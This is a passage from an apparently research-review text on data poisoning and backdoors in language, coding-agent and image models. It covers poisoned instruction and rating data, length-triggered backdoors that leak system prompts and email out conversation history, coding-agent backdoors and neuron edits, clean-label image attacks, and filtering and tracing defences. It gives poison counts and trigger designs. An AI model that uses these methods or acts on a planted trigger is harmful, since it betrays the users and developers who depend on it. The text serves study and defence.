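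The measures alone could account for part of the difference. Graf and colleagues compared the same preference before and after fine-tuning, so they could calculate how much survived. Hu and colleagues could not, because their pretrained models had not learned the format of the test. They hypothesise that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through post-training. But their larger models may also have learned the planted rule better in the first place, or become better at acting on it, and their data can't separate these possibilities.

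Graf and colleagues do not explain the trend they found. The training data grew with the model, so at a fixed poisoning rate the largest model was trained on twenty times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. The trend is therefore not due to a shortage of poison in the larger models. Larger models may learn more from the same clean examples and so move further from what they learned in pretraining, but the experiment did not test this.

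The preferences may have faded because they had no trigger, since clean chat examples use the same kinds of question and answer and probably many of the same weights. But this doesn't explain why they faded more in larger models, and the preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted were still measurable after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Larger models may separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones more sharply, which could explain both trends, because clean training could then change their ordinary behaviour a great deal without changing the triggered behaviour. Testing this conjecture would require planting both kinds of behaviour in the same models and giving them the same post-training.

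Other results do not support a general rule about size. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, only the prompt-repeating attack became clearly more effective in larger models. Zhan and colleagues' backdoors all started at 100%, which makes their survival easy to compare, and they survived best in the mid-sized model. However, the largest model came from a newer family, so size was not the only difference.

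All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three sizes. They also note that many developers now add a stage of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how much of the poison's effect survives it. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers find out by planting harmless backdoors in large training runs at several poisoning rates. Because the developers would know the triggers, they could measure how much of the planted behaviour remained after each stage.

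## Poisoning the data that crowdworkers, users and contractors supply

Most of the experiments on persistence assumed that the post-training data was clean. An attacker who can add to that data does not need a behaviour that survives post-training. But developers choose who supplies the data, so the attacker can't just publish a web page and wait for it to be scraped.

### How developers make post-training data

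Developers pay annotators, often crowdworkers hired online, to write the instructions and example answers used in fine-tuning. For preference training, other annotators choose the better of two answers from the model. Chatbot users also contribute data when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers also buy data from contractors, download public datasets, and use larger models to generate examples for smaller ones.

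| | Web data for pretraining | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write into it | Anyone who can publish or comment on a web page | Annotators, contractors, publishers of datasets and, through feedback, users |
| How much there is | Up to trillions of tokens | Often thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples |
| How closely people read it | Hardly at all; programs do the filtering | Reviewers can check samples or, in a small set, every example |
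| How it shapes behaviour | Indirectly, through general text | Directly, by showing or rating the assistant's answers |

Poisoned fine-tuning examples affect the model directly, partly because of how the loss is computed. Each example consists of a prompt and an answer, and developers usually compute the loss on the answer alone. The model learns to produce the answer given the prompt, but not to write the prompt itself, so all the training signal from a poisoned example can go into the planted response.

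User feedback is the most open of these sources, since anyone with an account can rate an answer. But a rating gives an attacker little control, because it applies only to an answer the model has already written, and the developer decides whether to train on the rating.

### Poisoned instructions and answers

Wan and colleagues described the best-known early attack on instruction data in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). They assumed that the attacker contributes examples to a public collection, and made models misbehave whenever the input mentioned a chosen phrase. The planted behaviour included shifts in sentiment and nonsensical text, according to *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). Like the fine-tuning attacks of Souly and colleagues, this one needed no more than about 100 poisoned examples.

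Filters for harmful content can catch poisoned examples that contain harmful answers. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, tested whether an attack could work without such answers. Each of their poisoned examples contained a harmful question with a trigger word, followed by a one-word agreement. The training data also included an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger, each followed by a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless.

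They fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. They asked each model 100 new harmful questions that it had refused before fine-tuning. The attack success rate was the share of triggered questions that drew an answer another language model judged unsafe. Once the training set held more than about 50 poisoned examples, the models gave the word of agreement almost every time they saw the trigger, and in 60% to 80% of tests they went on to produce harmful content. The threshold was roughly the same for both models and all sizes of training set. Without the trigger, the smaller model's rate of unsafe answers stayed below 15%.

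This is probably because text that opens with agreement usually goes on to help. Tan and colleagues compare the word to a switch that turns compliance on. In a further test, they removed all harmful questions from the training data, so the model learned only to agree to harmless requests after the trigger. The word appeared reliably once the data included about 150 poisoned examples. The smaller Llama model then answered about 20% of harmful questions unsafely with the trigger, compared with about 5% without it.

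GPT-3.5-turbo learned the one-word answer just as reliably but stopped there, so its attack success rate was close to zero. Tan and colleagues suggest that stronger safety training taught it to separate agreeing from answering. But every poisoned example ended after one word, so the model may have just copied the examples more exactly. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it gave unsafe answers to about 15% of harmful questions that lacked the trigger, so the trigger made it safer.

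Fifty poisoned examples make up 0.5% of a set of 10,000 but 5% of a set of 1,000, so the poison is less than 1% of the data, as Tan and colleagues describe it, only in their larger sets.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, used the length of the input as a trigger instead of a word. Language models receive information about each token's position to account for word order, and a model can learn to respond to that information as it would to a phrase. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, the attack needed as few as 90 poisoned examples, which paired long inputs with malicious outputs.

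In one demonstration, the model revealed its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, once the input passed a certain length. It also revealed prompts it had never seen in training, including random strings of letters and digits, so it had learned a general rule rather than memorized a particular text. In another demonstration, the model tried to send the conversation history through a mock email function in 75% of trials with conversations longer than 700 tokens. The researchers call this a proof of concept whose reliability depends on the model and how it calls tools. After substantial retraining on an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time.

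When the trigger is length, the attacker doesn't need to add anything to the model's input, because an ordinary user will eventually have a long enough conversation. A tester can trigger the backdoor the same way, and the researchers note that defenders who know about the attack can find it by varying an input's length while keeping its meaning the same.

### How a poisoned rating reaches the assistant

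A rating usually affects the assistant through a reward model, which is a separate model trained to predict human ratings. The developer uses the raters' choices to train it to give each answer a score, r. The difference between two scores determines how likely the reward model considers it that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Training raises this probability for the answers that raters chose. In the final stage, the assistant generates new answers, and the reward model scores them for reinforcement learning.

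Suppose a malicious rater puts a trigger into prompts that ask for something harmful, and always chooses the more harmful answer. Each of these ratings raises the harmful answer's score and lowers the harmless one's. Honest ratings don't correct this, because their prompts lack the trigger. Reinforcement learning then rewards the assistant for harmful answers to triggered prompts.

Rando and Tramèr tested this in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), with models of up to 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.5% of the rated pairs reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the harmful answer from 75% to 44% on prompts with the trigger, which is worse than guessing. But the attacker had to poison at least about 5% of the pairs for the backdoor to last through both stages and make the assistant comply with harmful requests in general.

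The difference arises mainly because an attacker who poisons fine-tuning data can show the model exactly what to say, whereas in reinforcement learning the assistant has to produce a harmful answer itself before the reward model can reward it. An assistant that has already learned to refuse seldom produces one.

A hypothetical example shows how much the share of prompts containing the trigger matters. Suppose the developer uses 10,000 prompts in reinforcement learning, and the assistant at first answers 2% of triggered prompts harmfully. If 0.5% of the prompts contain the trigger, the assistant sees it 50 times and gives about one harmful answer. If 5% contain it, the assistant sees it 500 times and gives about ten. Each reward makes the next harmful answer more likely, so ten early rewards may start a steady rise in harmful answers where one may not be enough. Developers also usually penalise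 the assistant for moving far from its starting behaviour, which works against the effect of a few rewards.

Poisoning 5% of the ratings would be hard for a single rater. If 40 people shared the work equally, each would supply 2.5% of the ratings, so two of them would have to collude and falsify everything they submitted. A contractor that supplies all the ratings could reach 5% alone. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the rated pairs. The attacker then doesn't have to wait for the assistant to produce a harmful answer, because the pair already contains one.

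### Coding agents, poisoned datasets and altered checkpoints

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and changes programs on a user's computer, so a backdoor in one can do more damage than a bad answer in a chat. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) could make coding agents run an attacker's code. The attacker can supply poisoned examples for the victim to train on, or train the model himself and publish the checkpoint for the victim to download.

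Three of the report's authors also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which measures the second kind of attack. Syros and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls all the fine-tuning and then publishes the model. They started with two models, of 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and about 2,400 correct solutions to programming tasks. They added poisoned examples equal to 25% or 50% of that number (roughly 600 or 1,200), each with a matching clean example, so the poison made up about a sixth or a quarter of the whole training set.

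An attack counted as successful only if the agent issued the harmful command and the command had its intended effect. On new tasks similar to the training data, attacks succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. On five unfamiliar software projects, they succeeded 33% to 63% of the time with the smaller amount of poison and 84% to 95% with the larger amount. The agents almost never issued the command without the trigger. The backdoor's success also depended on the program through which the model used its tools. For the smaller model, the success rate fell from 97% in the program used to create the training data to 37% in one that ran commands differently.

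These numbers are far above the 50 or 90 examples used in the attacks on chat answers. Syros and colleagues conclude that a reliable backdoor in a modern coding agent takes more than fine-tuning on a few poisoned examples. They tried only two amounts, so their experiment doesn't establish the minimum.

Fine-tuning also made the agents worse at their ordinary work. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. The researchers then raised it to 40.9% with a short stage of reinforcement learning on clean tasks, and the attack success rate stayed about the same. Someone who supplies only data can't add this stage, but the developer might add it without knowing about the poison. It is unclear whether the poison caused the drop, because the comparison was with the original model rather than with one fine-tuned on clean data. Syros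 and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores by about five points.

An attacker can also alter a checkpoint without training it. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a backdoor that Microsoft's researchers planted by editing fewer than ten neurons. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that the researchers chose rarely active neurons and changed them to detect a trigger and produce a command. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method.

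Comparing the weights with the developer's original copy protects against such an edit, but checking the training data does not. The edit makes large changes to a few weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. The comparison would probably be less useful against poisoned data, because the victim's own training introduces the backdoor and there may be no clean version of the finished model.

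### How well curation works

Developers can reply that they curate these datasets and restrict who can contribute, which is a strong answer to the claim that any outsider can poison a model. Tan and colleagues assume the attacker is a contractor, an annotator or a dataset provider. A developer can vet such people, trace a bad example to its supplier and remove everything else that supplier sent.

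The reply is weaker for public datasets because the developer may not know who contributed to them. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* compares these datasets to the shared software components that attackers compromised in the SolarWinds and XZ Utils incidents. Developers can inspect code, but they often treat large datasets as black boxes.

Small datasets make inspection practical. If 50 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 500 chosen at random has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one, but must also recognise it as poison. A single one-word agreement to a harmful request could pass for an annotator's mistake, while fifty identical ones would stand out to anyone who sorted the data by answer. Tan and colleagues recommend looking for such clusters, but warn that an attacker could use several triggers to make the pattern less obvious.

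The other recent attacks left visible signs too. The poisoned examples in *MetaBackdoor* paired ordinary inputs with malicious outputs, which a reviewer could notice without knowing that length was the trigger. In *Kerkoporta*, the model's written reasoning in the poisoned examples explicitly mentioned the trigger. When Syros and colleagues removed those passages, the attack success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to 0% for the larger one. They cite a newer attack in which the reasoning looks harmless, so later attacks may not leave this sign.

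Ratings are harder to check one at a time. Honest raters often disagree about which of two answers is better, so a single false rating looks like a difference of opinion. Developers can give the same pair to several people and look for raters who often disagree with the majority. But this multiplies the cost, and it fails if one dishonest contractor employs all the raters.

Automatic screening has performed poorly in tests. Wan and colleagues found that filtering the data gave only moderate protection and made the model less accurate. The researchers at ServiceNow tried data screening, safeguards at run time and a detector that examines a model's weights. These either failed to lower the attack success rate or were impractical, partly because they raised too many false alarms. The three defences that the *MetaBackdoor* researchers tested failed or caught the attack only by accident. None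 of these experiments gave poisoned examples to a company's own reviewers, so they do not measure how much poison human curation would catch.

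## Targeted errors without a trigger, and poison that looks harmless

A human reviewer can reject a poisoned example only if something about it looks wrong, so researchers have tried to make clean-label poison, meaning training examples that look correctly labeled. They have often tested it in triggerless attacks, which cause errors on ordinary, unaltered inputs, so the two ideas are easy to confuse. Clean-label poison can also be used in attacks that need a trigger.

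Suppose an attacker wants a mushroom classifier to call a toxic mushroom edible. He could add photographs of that mushroom, labelled "edible", to the training data. This attack has no trigger, but an expert would notice the wrong labels. He could also add photographs of many toxic mushrooms beside a blue coin, all labelled "edible". The coin is a trigger, and the labels are still wrong. In the clean-label version of either attack, he adds correctly labelled photographs of edible mushrooms, with pixel changes too faint to see.

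### How correct labels can teach an error

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, made a network misclassify one chosen image, the target t. They started with a base image b from the class that they wanted the network to assign, and looked for a poisoned image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here f gives the features the network computes just before its last layer. The first term brings the poisoned image's features close to the target's, the second keeps the image looking like the base to a person, and β sets the balance between them. If the target is a fish and the base a dog, an annotator will label the poisoned image "dog". When training moves the class boundary to fit that label, the fish usually ends up on the dog side too, because its features are almost the same as the poisoned image's.

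Shafahi and colleagues took a pretrained network and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poisoned image, and it always succeeded. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. They point out that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. Here the last layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit almost any labels. The attacker also had to know the network's weights, which is realistic when a developer builds on a public model.

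The attack was much harder when Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer. The earlier layers changed so that the poisoned image's features no longer matched the target's, and the boundary hardly moved. They needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

Learning its own features therefore gave the network some protection, although in Seddik and Seddik's experiments it made backdoors easier to plant. This is probably because a visible trigger is a real pattern that a network can learn to detect, whereas a match between two images' features is a coincidence that further training can undo. According to *MetaPoison* (2020), a 2017 study had concluded that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learning algorithms. *MetaPoison* then reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch.

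*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs less computation and targets individual training steps. As with clean training and backdoors, the effect of a step depends on how two gradients align. Here one comes from the poisoned images with their correct labels, and the other from the target image with the attacker's wrong label. If they point in similar directions, learning the correctly labelled images also teaches the network the error. Geiping and colleagues therefore adjusted the poisoned images' pixels to align the gradients as closely as possible. They did this at the weights of a single trained network, with no guarantee that the gradients would stay aligned as a new network's weights changed. In their test, the similarity stayed positive throughout training.

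Poisoning usually takes more images when their labels must be correct, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. A logistic classifier has a weight for a feature whose value is 1 in the target image. A mislabelled copy of the target, on which the classifier's error is 0.95, changes the weight by 0.95 times the learning rate. A correctly labelled image can contain only a faint version of the feature, say 0.1, and the classifier's error on it is only 0.1. It changes the weight by 0.01 times the learning rate, so 95 such images have the effect of one mislabelled copy.

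On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, Geiping and colleagues changed 0.05% of the images by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. Networks newly trained on the altered data then classified the target image as the attacker's chosen class 80% of the time. Making the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for *MetaPoison*'s method.

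### How much depends on the test

Success rates like these can be misleading. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) repeated four earlier attacks in settings close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time. One was the triggerless attack from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu and colleagues, 2019), designed to work on models the attacker has not seen. The 2020 paper also tested all four attacks under the same rules, with 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the training set, and small pixel changes.

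| Attack | Trigger | Success in a setting like the original | Success against networks trained from scratch, common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching features (Shafahi and colleagues) | No | 92% | 1.3% |
| Surrounding the target's features (Zhu and colleagues) | No | 88% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | Yes | 86% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Yes | 69% | 2.7% |

The last column puts three of the attacks at a disadvantage, because their designers meant them for retraining an existing network. When Schwarzschild and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network whose weights the attacker knew, the two triggerless attacks succeeded 22% and 33% of the time. Both rates fell to 7% when the attacker didn't know the network's design. The clean-label backdoor's poor result can't be explained the same way, since its designers had tested it on networks trained from scratch.

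Ordinary training choices made the attacks much less successful. With a standard optimiser and random flips and crops of the training images, the success rate of Shafahi and colleagues' attack fell from 92% to 51%, and that of Zhu and colleagues' from 88% to 19%. Flipping the target image left to right cut the first attack's success rate to 7%, so an attacker who wants to fool a camera in the street can't rely on a poison made for one photograph. Some of the supposedly clean images were visibly damaged, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable. When the researchers varied the size of the dataset but kept 1% of the images poisoned, success rates changed with no consistent trend. They concluded that the poisoning rate alone is a poor basis for comparing attacks.

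Later work tried to beat the benchmark. Geiping and colleagues reported an average success rate of 30% to 41% on the from-scratch test, depending on how many networks they used to make the poison. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 26% for the same attack. Much of the improvement came from imitating, while making the poison, the flips and crops that the victim applies to training images. In an easier test that allowed larger pixel changes, this raised the success rate from 32.5% to 91%.

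The critique therefore exposed weaknesses in particular attacks but did not establish a limit on clean-label poison. Success still depends on things an outsider may not know, such as the victim model's network design. Poison made with one design worked on 45% of targets when the victim used the same design and 8% when it used another. In Geiping and colleagues' test on Google's commercial training service, the attacker's chosen label was the top prediction in one run out of five.

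### Images with captions from the web

An attacker does not need clean-label poison when he can write the labels, as he can for models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learn from images and captions scraped from the web. One network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and another does the same for each caption. Contrastive training moves the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart. To classify a photograph, the user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase.

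In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) paired a target image with captions that mention the wrong class. Training can fit such a pair by moving either the image's embedding or the caption's, but only moving the image's embedding helps the attacker. They therefore used varied captions with the same image, because training can move one image's embedding more easily than the embeddings of many captions.

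Three poisoned pairs in a dataset of three million put the target in the chosen class, out of 1,000 classes, 40% of the time. In a different dataset of 15 million, the same poisoning rate of 0.0001%, or 15 pairs, succeeded 20% of the time. These results show no sign that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant, as Souly and colleagues found for language models. However, the datasets differed in more than size, and Carlini and Terzis trained only 32 models, so chance may account for part of the gap.

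A backdoor that a small patch on any image could trigger took about 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the smaller dataset, and succeeded half the time. Carlini and Terzis note that earlier clean-label attacks needed about 1% of the training data, and estimate that a similar rate would mean changing a million images in CLIP's dataset.

Uncurated captions make the attack easier because nobody reads the image-caption pairs before training. Web captions are also often wrong or only loosely related to their images, so a mismatched pair does not stand out. Automatic cleaning removes duplicates and obvious errors, but it is not designed to stop an attacker. Human labelling would help, but Carlini and Terzis cite an estimate of several million dollars for labelling ImageNet, which is far smaller than CLIP's dataset. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, reports that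 later researchers extended such backdoors to graph data and to training shared among many participants.

### Nightshade and the artists

*Nightshade* (2023) describes a poisoning attack on text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts. The attack spoils the pictures a model makes of one subject, such as dogs. An artist can use it by altering images before publishing them, and to a person each altered image still matches its caption. The attack has no trigger in the sense used here, because an ordinary request for the subject is enough to produce a spoiled picture.

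The paper claims that the approach is practical and expresses the hope that such tools will encourage developers to negotiate licences for training data. The poison can serve that purpose without ruining every model, as long as it makes unlicensed scraping look riskier than paying.

Its effect on commercial models is still disputed. Laboratory success can't settle the dispute because companies may filter, resize or recaption images before training. Schwarzschild and colleagues' results show that such changes can defeat clean-label poison, but Geiping and colleagues' results show that an attacker who anticipates a change can sometimes overcome it.

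### Text that never mentions what it teaches

Poisoned text can also be concealed by leaving out the trigger. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made a classifier label negative sentences as positive whenever they mentioned a certain film. The trigger was the film's title, which ordinary users would type anyway. Fifty poisoned examples containing the title, in a training set of about 67,000, gave a 100% attack success rate. Fifty examples chosen for their effect on training, with none of the title's words, still gave 49%, and searching the data for the title would not have found them. Many of these examples were garbled negative sentences labelled positive, so they were not clean-label poison.

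Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, left out the planted response as well. They wanted to help dataset owners detect whether someone had trained a language model on their data. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret reply, both made of random tokens. Like Geiping and colleagues, the researchers searched for text whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for learning the secret pair. They mixed this text into the pretraining data, where it made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

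The test was whether each token of the secret reply was among the model's 20 most probable choices. For the largest model, this happened so often that the probability of getting the result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. This figure measures certainty that the model had learned from the dataset, not the attack's success rate. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a random token has only a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20. With four secret replies of five tokens each, just five hits out of 20 would have a probability of roughly 2 × 10⁻¹³. A model could therefore provide overwhelming evidence that it had learned from the dataset and still seldom write the whole reply.

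The poison was also easy to catch, because it read as gibberish and a standard quality classifier marked all of it as low quality. The method requires the owner to know the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives post-training. Their result shows that a model may learn a harmful statement even if a search of its training data doesn't find that statement.

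### False medical claims

Adding false statements to the training data is a simpler way to cause errors without a trigger. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues simulated such an attack on medical language models. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health research agency AHRQ. The dataset was the Pile, and a language model wrote the false text, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works.

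The team checked the trained models' answers for harm. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a reposted Ars Technica report, gives the results for false claims about vaccines. When these claims made up 0.01% of the training data, more than 10% of answers contained wrong information. At 0.001%, more than 7% of answers were harmful. Unpoisoned models also make medical errors, so the increase over a clean model matters more than these rates. NYU Langone describes that increase as significant.

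The poisoned models still passed standard tests of medical knowledge, which is unsurprising if the tests cover all of medicine and the poison only a few topics. But because the errors needed no trigger, the team could look for them in ordinary answers. A program that compared answers with a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. That figure does not measure how often the program would flag a correct answer.

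The team also estimated that a similar attack on the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This assumes that the required share stays at 0.001%, or 20 million tokens in articles of about 500 tokens each. Souly and colleagues' results, which might suggest a far smaller number, may not apply here because they planted backdoors, and clean data rarely contradicts a rare trigger. Accurate pages about vaccines do contradict a false claim about them, so the number of articles needed probably depends on how much accurate text on the topic is in the training set.

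### Poisoning or ordinary learning

The table groups these attacks by whether they use a trigger and how the poison looks to a reader. Alber and colleagues' articles appear twice because a doctor would reject claims in them that another reader might accept.

| | Poisoned examples look wrong | Poisoned examples look correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Gu and colleagues; Carlini and Terzis (backdoor); Wallace and colleagues; Bouaziz and colleagues | The clean-label and hidden-trigger backdoors that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested |
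| No trigger | Carlini and Terzis (single image); Alber and colleagues, to a doctor | Shafahi and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues; Geiping and colleagues; *Nightshade*; Alber and colleagues, to a layperson |

A model that repeats a false medical claim has learned it from its training text. TechSpot, a technology news site, notes that Alber and colleagues' finding also applies to misinformation already online. Such misinformation differs from poison only in its author's intent, which has no effect on training.

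To understand the learning process, it is more informative to ask whether a person who believed the poisoned examples would make the same mistake. A person would, given Alber and colleagues' articles, planted brand preferences, the stories of propaganda networks, or Carlini and Terzis's false captions. Such material can mislead any learner that treats its data as true, even a program that only counts which of two statements is more common. The success of these attacks is therefore good evidence that outsiders can influence a model, but weak evidence that deep learning is especially vulnerable.

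The attacks of Shafahi and colleagues, Geiping and colleagues, and Bouaziz and colleagues would not mislead a person who studied the same data, because nobody would mistake a fish for a dog after studying correctly labelled photographs of dogs. These attacks exploit the way training adjusts a model's weights, which is closer to a weakness of the learning method itself. However, the easiest model to attack in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments was a linear classifier on fixed features, and training the whole network made their attack harder.

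The two kinds of poison also need different defences. A developer who checked every statement in a training set could remove false medical claims without knowing why anyone wrote them, but the same check would miss a poisoned photograph that was correctly labelled.

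## Whether poison can be found in the data or in the finished model

A developer can look for poisoned examples in the training set or for a planted behaviour in the trained model. Searching the data is hard largely because poisoned documents are rare.

### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose a training set contains a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents but also flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It flags about 248 poisoned documents and a million clean ones, so only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. Reading them all at a minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

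The filter is therefore poor at identifying poison, but it may still be good at removing it. If the developer discards everything it flags, the training set loses 0.1% of its data and keeps only two or three poisoned documents. That is far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor at any model size in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the filter looks for unusual text, however, the discarded data would come mainly from rare subjects, on which the training set has few other documents, so the loss could matter more than its size suggests.

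An attacker can respond by publishing more. If a filter catches a share r of the poisoned documents, n / (1 − r) of them must reach the filter for n to get through. If r is 99%, the attacker needs 25,000 documents to reach the filter instead of 250. At the rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, this would raise the number of attempts from 186,000 to 18.6 million.

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall (the share of poison they catch) because a small amount of poison is enough. In their experiments, a filter would have had to catch 99.5% of the 500,000 poisoned documents to leave only 2,500, at which the backdoor was barely measurable.

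The 99% recall figure is the weakest part of the example, because a developer can measure recall only on known kinds of poison. Documents from one attacker also tend to resemble each other, so a filter is likely to catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A filter that recognises 99 out of 100 kinds of poison has an average recall of 99%, but it lets through all 250 documents of the remaining kind. A developer may be able to tolerate discarding a million clean documents, but not missing an unknown kind of poison. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose about an ordinary-looking file path, which contains little that a filter for odd strings could detect.

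### Outliers inside the network

Some detectors examine how a trained network represents each example. The best known, spectral signatures, dates from 2018. The developer trains a network on the suspect data and records the activity of a late layer for each example as a list of numbers. Within each class, a program finds the direction in which these lists vary most around their average, and scores each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again.

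The method assumes that poisoned examples lie far enough from the clean ones to create that direction. If a share ε of the examples lies a distance Δ from the rest, and the clean examples have variance σ² in that direction, the total variance is

σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ².

If 5% of the examples are poisoned, Δ must be about 4.6σ for the poison to double the variance, but if only 250 in a billion are poisoned, Δ must be 2,000σ. Dividing the documents into groups would raise the poisoned share of any group that contained most of the poison.

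In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested their own implementation of spectral signatures on eight attacks against classifiers of small images. The table shows accuracy on images with the trigger. A perfect defence would raise this accuracy to about 86% or 87%, the level on clean images. Rows with the same description are separate attacks.

| Labels of the poisoned images | Poisoning rate (examples) | No defence | Spectral signatures |
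|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 20% | 31% |
| Wrong | 1.5% | 50% | 78% |
| Wrong | 5% | 13% | 14% |
| Wrong | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| Correct | 1.5% | 76% | 85% |
| Correct | 5% | 42% | 86% |
| Correct, simpler attack | 5% | 72% | 83% |
| Correct, simpler attack | 10% | 52% | 72% |

The method almost completely stopped two of the clean-label attacks but had little effect on mislabelled poison at a rate of 5%. Two related methods did worse. Khaddaj and colleagues add that an attacker who knows about this type of defence can make poison that does not stand out inside the network.

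### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every detector depends on some assumption about the clean data or the attack. Classical statistical methods can find planted data points because the statistician knows something about the genuine ones, for instance that they follow a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

They support the argument with two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained network towards "cat". Unaltered photographs could also happen to include many cats in hats, and training on them could produce the same backdoor. In the second, they left the training set unchanged. The network had learned from ImageNet's own pictures of tennis balls to predict "tennis ball" when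 someone added a ball to another picture, so the ball worked as a trigger that nobody had planted.

The same training set could come from an attacker or from chance, so no program that sees only the data can tell which produced it. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about language models. An instruction to answer in Spanish changes a model's behaviour much as a trigger does, so a search for everything that acts like a trigger would raise many false alarms. The post concludes that a defender has to know the attacker's objective.

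This conclusion is too strong, because a defender can make other assumptions, such as that a model has memorised its poison. The argument also matters less if a developer would remove a harmful rule whatever its origin. Legitimate documents don't have to teach an agent to run a stranger's program, so a developer can search for that behaviour without deciding whether anyone planted it. The developer still needs some idea of which behaviours to search for.

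### Tracing an output to training examples

Khaddaj and colleagues' own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the network's average output for the given label, on examples with some feature, after training on k other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example changes the output. An effective backdoor must be strong at some k, because the poison raises the output from low to high. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a detector would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

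To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they traced the network's outputs to individual training examples. For each attack they trained 100,000 networks on random parts of the data, usually half of it. They then approximated the output on an example z as a sum of weights,

output(z) ≈ Σ w(z, i),

where the sum covers each training example i that was present, and w(z, i) is that example's effect on z. Poisoned examples strongly support each other, so a program looks for a group with large weights between its members. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that, when the strength assumption holds and the approximation is accurate enough, the best group is exactly the poisoned examples. Finding the best group is too slow in practice, so they used an approximate search.

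They removed the 10% of training images with the highest scores (20% in one test) and trained again. Accuracy on images with the trigger was then 83% to 85% in all eight tests, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival defence, based on the assumption that poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones, did slightly better in six tests but reached only 71% in another.

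Tracing initially failed in one of the tests with 5% poison. Random halves of the data contained so much poison that adding more changed nothing, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% portions solved the problem, but a developer who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned would have to try several sizes.

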